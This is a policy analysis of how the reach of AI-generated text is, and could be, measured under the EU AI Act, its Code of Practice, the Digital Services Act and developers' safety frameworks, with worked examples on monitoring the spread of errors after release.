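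Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because the two groups may contain different kinds of pages. In a study by He and Govindan, machine-generated sites more often had a commercial purpose. People also write cheerfully when they are trying to sell something.

The four other results don't show that AI text has no effect. With about 33 monthly samples, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.34 to be statistically significant, so the test would miss a true correlation of 0.3 more often than not. In a survey, 83% of US adults agreed that AI text is making writing styles more uniform. The measured correlation for style, 0.24, is in that direction but too small to be conclusive.

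The test of factual accuracy is especially limited. Fifty annotators each checked claims from five articles, so the test covered at most 250 articles, or fewer than eight per month. It also counted a claim as false only if reliable sources contradicted it. Annotators would probably have marked an invented detail that no source mentions as "Not Enough Evidence", so it would not have raised the measured error rate.

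## What do current risk assessments say about reach?

EU law treats reach as a factor in a model's risk, but it mostly measures reach by counting the people and businesses that use the model. The studies described so far measured how much AI-generated material people publish and, in some cases, who encounters it. The two approaches can give very different results.

In a hypothetical case, model A has 10,000 business customers, who use it only to summarize internal documents. Model B has 200 customers, all of which run websites, and 20 million people a month read the articles it writes for them. A has fifty times the reach of B if reach is measured by number of customers, but only B has any reach if it is measured by number of outside readers.

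### Two routes to "systemic risk" in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 3 defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, rights or society. The impact must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which usually means the chain of companies that build a model into their products. A flaw in one model could reach thousands of products this way, but the definition doesn't mention text that people copy out of those products.

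Article 51 sets out two ways for a model to get this status. One is to have high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The other is a decision by the European Commission that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact. For that decision, the Commission must consider seven criteria in the Act's Annex XIII. Five concern the model itself, such as the size of its training data and its benchmark results. The other two concern reach:

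- whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach, which the Act presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it
- the number of registered end users, for which the Act sets no threshold

The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats the EU AI Act's compute threshold as a sign that a model could affect the market through its reach or its harms, but training compute doesn't measure how many people use a model. A model above the threshold can qualify for systemic-risk status before anyone has used it. Having 10,000 business users doesn't automatically give a model that status, because the Commission still has to weigh the other criteria.

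It is unclear whether wide use alone could be enough for the EU AI Act to treat a model as posing systemic risk if the model is well behind the best ones. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, states that systemic risks increase with both capabilities and reach. Recital 111 treats high-impact capabilities and a significant market impact due to reach as alternatives. But under Article 3, the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, and recitals can help interpret a law's articles but can't override them.

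### A proposal for counting users

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to measure reach under the Act. It focuses mainly on biases that matter only when many people use a model. A slight political slant might hardly affect one user, but it could shift public opinion if millions of people encounter it. Röttger and colleagues consider such harms less severe than those from the most advanced capabilities, but almost certain to be happening already.

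Current risk assessments define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. This includes somebody who types a question into a chatbot, but not somebody who reads an AI-generated article without knowing its origin. The assessments argue that if such readers counted, every internet user could be within reach of the major models, and the measure would be useless to regulators.

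That is a good objection to counting everyone who has ever encountered a model's output, but a weaker one to counting how often people encounter it, because those totals could still differ greatly between models. To count encounters, however, a regulator would have to attribute published text to particular models, which is much harder than asking companies for user numbers.

Under the proposal, every company that offers access to a model and has enough users would report three numbers each month:

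1. registered users who sent the model more than a set number of requests
2. internet addresses that did the same without registering
3. customers who did so through an API, which lets other software use the model

The authority would add up the reports for each model and compare the total with a threshold, probably in the millions. One API customer may run an app with a million users, so the company behind the app would report its own users too. This would count some people twice. Röttger and colleagues expect the double counting to be negligible but have no data to test this.

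The study rejects public substitutes such as download counts, GitHub stars and news coverage, which measure popularity rather than use. It also rejects surveys, because people often don't know which model version they are using. The study is outside advice and doesn't represent the Commission's position.

### What the Code of Practice requires

Providers can voluntarily use the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Code's safety chapter includes reach at several stages (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*).

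When identifying risks, providers must consider whether a risk grows with the model's reach. The possible sources of risk include the number of business users and end users, counting people who use the model inside another product. Providers must also report the model's past and expected use to the EU's AI Office. If a material change in use undermines their case that the risks are acceptable, they must update the report.

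Reach matters less when providers decide whether a risk is acceptable. They generally have to define risk tiers by the model's capabilities and may add other measures, so they can leave out the number of users. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Only the definition of harmful manipulation refers to audience size, since it covers attempts to influence "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers".

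An exemption also depends mainly on capability. A provider can skip some duties, such as publishing a summary of its risk report, if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The comparison covers risk scenarios, benchmark scores and the models' known characteristics. If the new model had the same scores but ten times as many users, the provider would have to consider the extra users only if they changed the risk scenarios or gave other reasonable grounds to think the risk had materially increased.

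The Code's rules on monitoring after release come closest to measuring the spread of outputs. Providers must gather information about a model's effects, taking into account eleven example methods. These include watching code repositories, known malware, forums and social media for patterns of use, and analyzing inputs and outputs with privacy-preserving logs, watermarks or metadata. As described earlier, a provider could combine these two methods to find its model's text online and match it to a stored answer, though the marks that Article 50 of the AI Act requires wouldn't be enough for this.

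But these methods are only examples. A provider could instead rely on user feedback, incident forms and rewards for reporting flaws, none of which would show how much of the model's text is on the web.

The Code also suggests limiting access at first and expanding it gradually as monitoring results come in. A provider that does this takes reach into account when deciding on a release, but controls only the number of users. A few early users could still publish text that millions of people read.

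### The Digital Services Act and ChatGPT

The Digital Services Act (2022) regulates online services rather than AI models. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, for which the Article 33 threshold is an average of 45 million monthly active recipients in the EU. People who only read posts on a platform such as Reddit count as recipients. The count therefore includes a platform's readers, regardless of whether the posts they read were written by people or generated by AI.

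On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot designated under the Digital Services Act (DSA) (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (The Next Web, 2026) reports 159 million monthly active users in the six months to March 2026, about 3.5 times the threshold for designation. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that this figure covers only users of ChatGPT's search function, so the total is higher.

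Designated services must assess their systemic risks at least once a year, and before they introduce features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 34 also requires them to analyze how the amplification and "potentially rapid and wide dissemination" of content that is illegal or breaks their own terms affect these risks. That analysis would not have to cover an AI-written post that is legal and within Reddit's rules, however many people saw it, but Reddit must still assess broader risks, such as effects on elections.

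ChatGPT amplifies content most clearly when it selects which websites to cite. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI should assess how this affects publishers' visibility. They think the ordinary chat function may also count as a "related system" that OpenAI must assess, but this is unsettled. Article 34 also covers risks from how people use a service, which could arguably include text they generate in ChatGPT and post elsewhere.

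These duties apply to ChatGPT only from January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026). Approved researchers can then request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks. They could ask how often ChatGPT shows users a given source. Audits that send their own test questions can't measure this.

### Developers' frameworks

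AI companies also publish frameworks that set out which risks they test for and which results would require stronger safeguards. The table describes the versions that the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists for November 2025. Companies revise them often, so later versions may differ.

| Framework | Main areas with capability thresholds | Persuasion or manipulation |
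|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | No threshold |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI research | No threshold |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | The same weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, harmful manipulation | Threshold for harmful manipulation |

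All three set their thresholds by what a model can do, not by how many people use it or read its output. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would give significant help to someone trying to build such weapons. A single user may be enough to cause a disaster of this kind, so the number of users is a poor guide to how bad the worst outcome could be.

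The effect of persuasion on society depends heavily on audience size. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o in 2024, it compared how AI-written and human-written texts affected people's political opinions. The AI texts were not more persuasive overall, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons, and OpenAI rated the risk as medium. The test measured how the texts affected people who read them, but it did not measure how many people would come across such texts.

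In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. The company now handles the risk through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. The revised framework sets thresholds only for risks that meet several criteria, including that the harm is immediate or irreversible. A gradual shift in public opinion would probably not qualify.

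OpenAI's investigations do measure spread in some cases. They recorded the views of individual Rybar tweets and graded campaigns on the Breakout Scale. But this work is separate from the framework, so finding that a campaign had spread widely would not by itself put a model over one of the framework's thresholds.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. The threshold covers a model's ability to change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations as they interact with it. That describes a person talking to a chatbot better than a person reading an article that somebody else generated.

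### Usage studies stop at the chat

Providers' studies of chat use give much more detail than a count of users. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) reports that by July 2025, about 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week. Writing was the most common use at work, and in about two thirds of all writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied. This suggests that AI-edited text may be more common than AI-generated text in what users take from the chat, but the study, like providers' other usage data, doesn't track text outside the chat.

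Usage data supply only the first of the three numbers needed to estimate how often people read a model's published output:

readings = outputs × share published × average readings per published output

Suppose a model writes 100 million documents a month. If users publish 1% of them and each published document is read 100 times, including readings of copies, the total is 100 million readings. If users publish 0.1% and each is read 10 times, the total is 1 million. The provider's usage statistics would be the same in both cases.

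### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) that testing a model alone can't establish whether it is safe, because harm also depends on who uses it and what happens afterwards. They therefore divide evaluation into three layers, which the table applies to false health information.

| Layer | Question | Possible evidence |
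|---|---|---|
| Capability | How often does the model make false health claims? | Answers to test questions |
| Human interaction | Do users believe the claims and act on them? | Experiments with users |
| Systemic impact | Does the model change what the wider public reads and believes? | Monitoring after release |

Weidinger and colleagues reviewed existing safety evaluations and found that most were in the capability layer. They suggest that model developers be mainly responsible for that layer, product companies for the human interaction layer, and governments and other public bodies for the systemic impact layer.

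The developers' thresholds above belong mostly to the first layer, while OpenAI's persuasion test and DeepMind's manipulation threshold extend into the second. Someone who reads a copy of the bicycle guide never interacts with the model, so any effect on that reader belongs to the third. Estimates of prevalence and reach are useful there, but they don't measure impact on their own. For example, an estimate that 24% of web pages contain AI text doesn't show whether those pages mislead anyone.

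## Should measured reach count in deployment decisions?

Developers decide whether to release a model, how widely to offer it, which flaws to fix first and when to withdraw it. The main argument for considering reach in these decisions is that expected harm depends on both how often the model produces a flaw and how many people encounter it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves, and recommends assessments that connect capabilities to the context of use and the resulting harm. However, Bodkin and colleagues point out that most proposed conditions for pausing or restricting AI have so far been technical.

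### How often might people read one mistake?

In an invented example, a model's users generate 10,000 documents a day that give the wrong dose of a common medicine. They publish 1% of these documents. Each published document gets one reading every two days and stays online for 200 days. The earlier formula for readings then becomes:

readings = flawed outputs per day × share published × readings per item per day × days online

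readings = 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 200 = 10,000

Each day of the model's output therefore leads to 10,000 readings of the mistake. The calculation follows the general approach of *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which breaks a scenario into parameters, estimates each one and carries the uncertainty through to the total. The table varies one factor at a time over ranges that are also invented.

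| Factor | Range | Resulting readings |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs per day | 5,000 to 20,000 | 5,000 to 20,000 |
| Share published | 0.1% to 10% | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Readings per item per day | 0.025 to 10 | 500 to 200,000 |
| Days online | 40 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 50,000 |

The first range is the narrowest because a developer can test for the flaw and count requests. The range for readings is the widest because audience sizes vary so much. For example, views of the six Rybar tweets ranged from 57 to over 150,000.

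If the factors are independent and each range is a 95% interval from a distribution that is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the total has a 95% interval of about 155 to 644,000 readings. Readings per item account for 52% of the uncertainty (measured as variance on the logarithmic scale), the share published for 31%, days online for 15% and flawed outputs for only 3%. More testing of the model would therefore hardly narrow the estimate.

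Readership is also hard to sample. If 9,999 documents get 10 readings each and one gets a million, the average is 110. A random sample of 100 documents has a 99% chance of missing the popular one, in which case the estimated average would be 10.

Some decisions don't require this information. If a new version of a model replaces the old one and people use it in the same way, the last three factors cancel out. Halving the rate of flawed outputs then halves the number of times people read one, however large that number was. Reach matters more when a developer has to choose which of two flaws to fix, or decide whether a remaining flaw is serious enough to delay a launch.

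### Mistakes that outlast the model

Correcting or withdrawing a model doesn't remove the text that people have already published. In the example, suppose the developer fixes the flaw after 100 days. By then, 10,000 flawed documents are online, and people have read them 250,000 times. The documents stay online for another 150 days on average, and people read them 750,000 more times, so three quarters of the readings come after the fix. That share would be smaller if most people read a document soon after its publication.

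Fixing the flaw after 10 days instead would cut total readings from a million to 100,000. That is a reason to look for published mistakes early, even if the first estimates are rough.

### When many documents share one mistake

People often check a claim by looking at several sources. Suppose each source gets one in ten yes-or-no safety questions wrong, and a reader goes with the majority of three sources. If the sources make their mistakes independently, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If one model wrote all three and always gives the same answer, the majority is wrong 10% of the time. The average number of wrong sources is the same in both cases, but in the second, checking more of them doesn't help.

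Algorithmic monoculture is the reliance of many decision-makers on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed mathematically in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that it can make a group's decisions worse overall, even when the algorithm is more accurate for each member alone. Their main examples were hiring and lending, where organizations screen applicants, so the result doesn't directly measure the effect of published text.

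Different companies' models also share mistakes:

- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.
- Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3.
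- Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave nearly 40,000 programming prompts to each of five models from four companies. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of each model's answers recommended at least one software package that didn't exist. All five models invented 104 of the same package names.

Shared package names are a security problem because an attacker can publish malicious code under one invented name, wait for programmers to install it, and potentially reach users of all five models. About 1% of the invented names in Churilov's study were registered within six months, at least one of them with malware.

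Mistakes that different providers' models share strengthen the case for measuring AI text across the whole sector. They also make it harder to justify restricting one provider, because users of a withdrawn model may switch to another that makes the same mistake. Churilov notes that further training by one provider wouldn't remove a name that every provider's model invents.

Human mistakes aren't always independent either. Authors copy wrong references from one another, and many people believe the same myths. Spiro found that before ChatGPT, human forecasters' biases across five subject areas already resembled the models' biases, which suggests the models learned them from people.

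*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that any measurement of monoculture depends on what researchers would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions they compare. For example, the 33% baseline assumes that all three wrong answers are equally tempting. If one of them is a common misconception, even people answering independently would often choose it. Monoculture can also have benefits. Kim, Garg and colleagues cite a theoretical result that it can help job applicants on average, because those who receive offers have more choice of employer.

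There is little evidence on how far models' shared errors spread to people. Spiro examined 179 forecasting questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. Human forecasts moved toward the models' answers, but the effect was not statistically significant after adjusting for movement toward the true outcome. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. The forecasters were unusually skilled, so other people may be more easily influenced.

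Models' mistakes in scientific papers can favor particular people. Zhao and colleagues found that when invented references named real researchers, those researchers had 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable real references. Even if each mistake has little effect, thousands of them could shift credit toward scientists who are already prominent.

### Arguments against using reach

Proposals for post-deployment monitoring, the study of a model's use and effects after release, are older than ChatGPT. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone, 2021) proposed that governments track the deployment of AI systems and the harm they cause. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) suggests watching online content for AI outputs as one source of data. It recommends that governments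 link such data to specific responses, such as new safeguards or corrections to a deployed model. There are several objections to using reach in this way.

Reach is useful in deployment decisions only when combined with a measure of how often the text is wrong, since an accurate guide that is widely read does more good than harm. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that ten models invented between 11.4% and 56.8% of the references they supplied. If the worst model supplied as many references per user as the best, it would produce about as many invented references with a fifth of the users. A regulator who looked only at user numbers would underestimate the harm done by the less popular model.

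People choose what to publish, so someone who posts medical advice without checking it shares responsibility for any mistakes and may be in the best position to catch them. In İlter's audit of 50 survey papers, two papers contained 11 of the 13 invented references, which suggests that a few careless authors can cause much of the problem. However, the much larger audit in *The Lancet* found that most affected papers had only one or two invented references. When mistakes are spread that thinly, a developer can reduce them at the source more easily than thousands of authors can notice them separately.

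A new model's reach can be measured only after release, but developers can forecast it using data from earlier models. After launch, they can use the measurements to help decide whether to expand access or restrict a feature.

**Detectors can't identify which provider's model produced a text.** To measure the spread of its own model's text, a developer would need a watermark or a search of its logs, with the limits described earlier. A public body that sets rules for the whole sector wouldn't need to know the provider.

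Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that a criterion based only on reach would burden more providers, including those with weaker models, and could draw attention away from the most dangerous capabilities. A threshold can also miss harm that is spread over many providers. Suppose one model has 100 million users and ten equally flawed models have 10 million each. The ten together cause as much harm as the one, but a threshold of 50 million users would apply only to the popular one. It would make more sense to use reach to decide how closely to monitor a known flaw than to treat every popular model as dangerous.

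**Companies can game measured reach.** Röttger and colleagues reject public measures such as forum activity and social media mentions partly because companies could easily manipulate them. Stein and colleagues warn that reporting misuse could give companies a reason to detect less of it. Counting reach could likewise discourage companies from searching for their models' published output, since a company that doesn't search won't find any. Outside audits could reduce this problem, but auditors would need access to the company's data.

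**Tracing threatens privacy.** A match between a public page and a stored conversation could reveal who wrote an anonymous article. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, concluded that providers that host their own services can track how and why people use their models without compromising privacy. But tracing individual documents is more intrusive than counting types of use. A provider could keep fingerprints of its outputs instead of full conversations and publish only totals. This would reduce the risk, but anyone with access to the fingerprints could still check whether a particular text came from the model.

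**Open-weight models are harder to monitor.** Anyone can download these models and run them on their own hardware. Stein and colleagues note that cloud companies could still supply some data, but small private hosts would be difficult to monitor. A rule based on provider data would therefore favor open models over hosted ones. But a developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded, so a forecast before release is more valuable for open models.

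### Three ways to use reach

| | Forecast before release | Monitoring after release | Sector-wide measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The developer | The developer, with outside audits | A public body |
| Data needed | Flaw rates from tests, and figures on how earlier models' output spread | Watermarks or stored fingerprints, samples of public pages, and readership data | Regular samples of public text and code, with older material as a control |
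| Decisions it could change | The size of the launch, limits on bulk generation, and whether to release the weights | Fixes, warnings, account restrictions and withdrawal | Rules for all providers, and checks by journals or software registries |

Before release, a developer would forecast the four factors in the example from its tests and the previous model's record. Methods for estimating the first factor already exist. Rare behaviors are easy to miss in testing. If a flaw appears in one output in a million, a test with 1,000 outputs has a 0.1% chance of finding it, but a model that writes 100 million outputs a day will produce it about 100 times a day.

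In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues sample many answers to each test question to estimate how likely that question is to produce a given behavior. They then extrapolate from the riskiest questions to predict what would happen with up to a thousand times as many. The forecasts are often useful but can be sensitive to the choice of test questions. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) offers another way to estimate the probability of harmful outputs.

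Neither method predicts how much of the output people will publish or read, and that gap caused most of the uncertainty in the example. An earlier model's record may also be a poor guide if the product changes. A coding agent that writes and posts articles from a single prompt could lead to far more published text than a chatbot with the same number of users. A forecast could justify a limited launch, but it would rarely be precise enough to justify refusing to release a model.

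**Monitoring after release.** A developer would set a threshold in advance and review the model if a particular flaw spread beyond it. Drug regulation offers a precedent. Stein and colleagues point out that the US Food and Drug Administration monitors medicines after approval and can add warnings or, in extreme cases, remove a drug from the market.

The rule should reward developers for measuring carefully. Suppose the threshold is a flaw in 0.4% of the model's published documents, and a review starts if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval exceeds it. A developer that finds 30 flawed documents in a sample of 10,000 has an estimate of 0.3%, but the interval extends to about 0.43%, so a review starts. If it finds 300 in a sample of 100,000, the interval extends only to about 0.34%, and no review starts. This gives the developer a reason to collect more data, although auditors would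 still have to check that the sample was representative. A full version of the rule would also weight each document by its readership.

This design would require much more data than companies now share. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average transparency score of AI companies fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the indicators and companies covered changed. Usage and impact after release were among the areas where companies disclosed least. Leading providers have since made significant progress in sharing usage information, according to a Partnership on AI review of 13 providers described in AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists privacy, shared infrastructure and the gap between usage data and knowledge of impacts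 as obstacles.

A public body could repeat the same measurements across the sector every few months without access to any company's logs. Zhao and colleagues' audit, which uses older papers as a baseline, shows how this could work for references. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) tested a similar idea by using Pangram to track signs of AI writing in public government documents, by country, from 2021 to 2026.

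*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for AI agents, compares several ways to monitor agents. Scans of public data take few resources and are easy to automate, but they make it hard to identify particular groups of users. Surveys can focus on specific groups but take more resources. Providers' data can be detailed but require access.

Sector-wide measurement would be most useful for mistakes that many models share. If a public body found that several models recommend the same nonexistent package, a software registry could block the name and protect users of all those models. Journals could check references more carefully in fields where invented ones are becoming more common. But sector-wide totals alone couldn't justify restricting a particular model.
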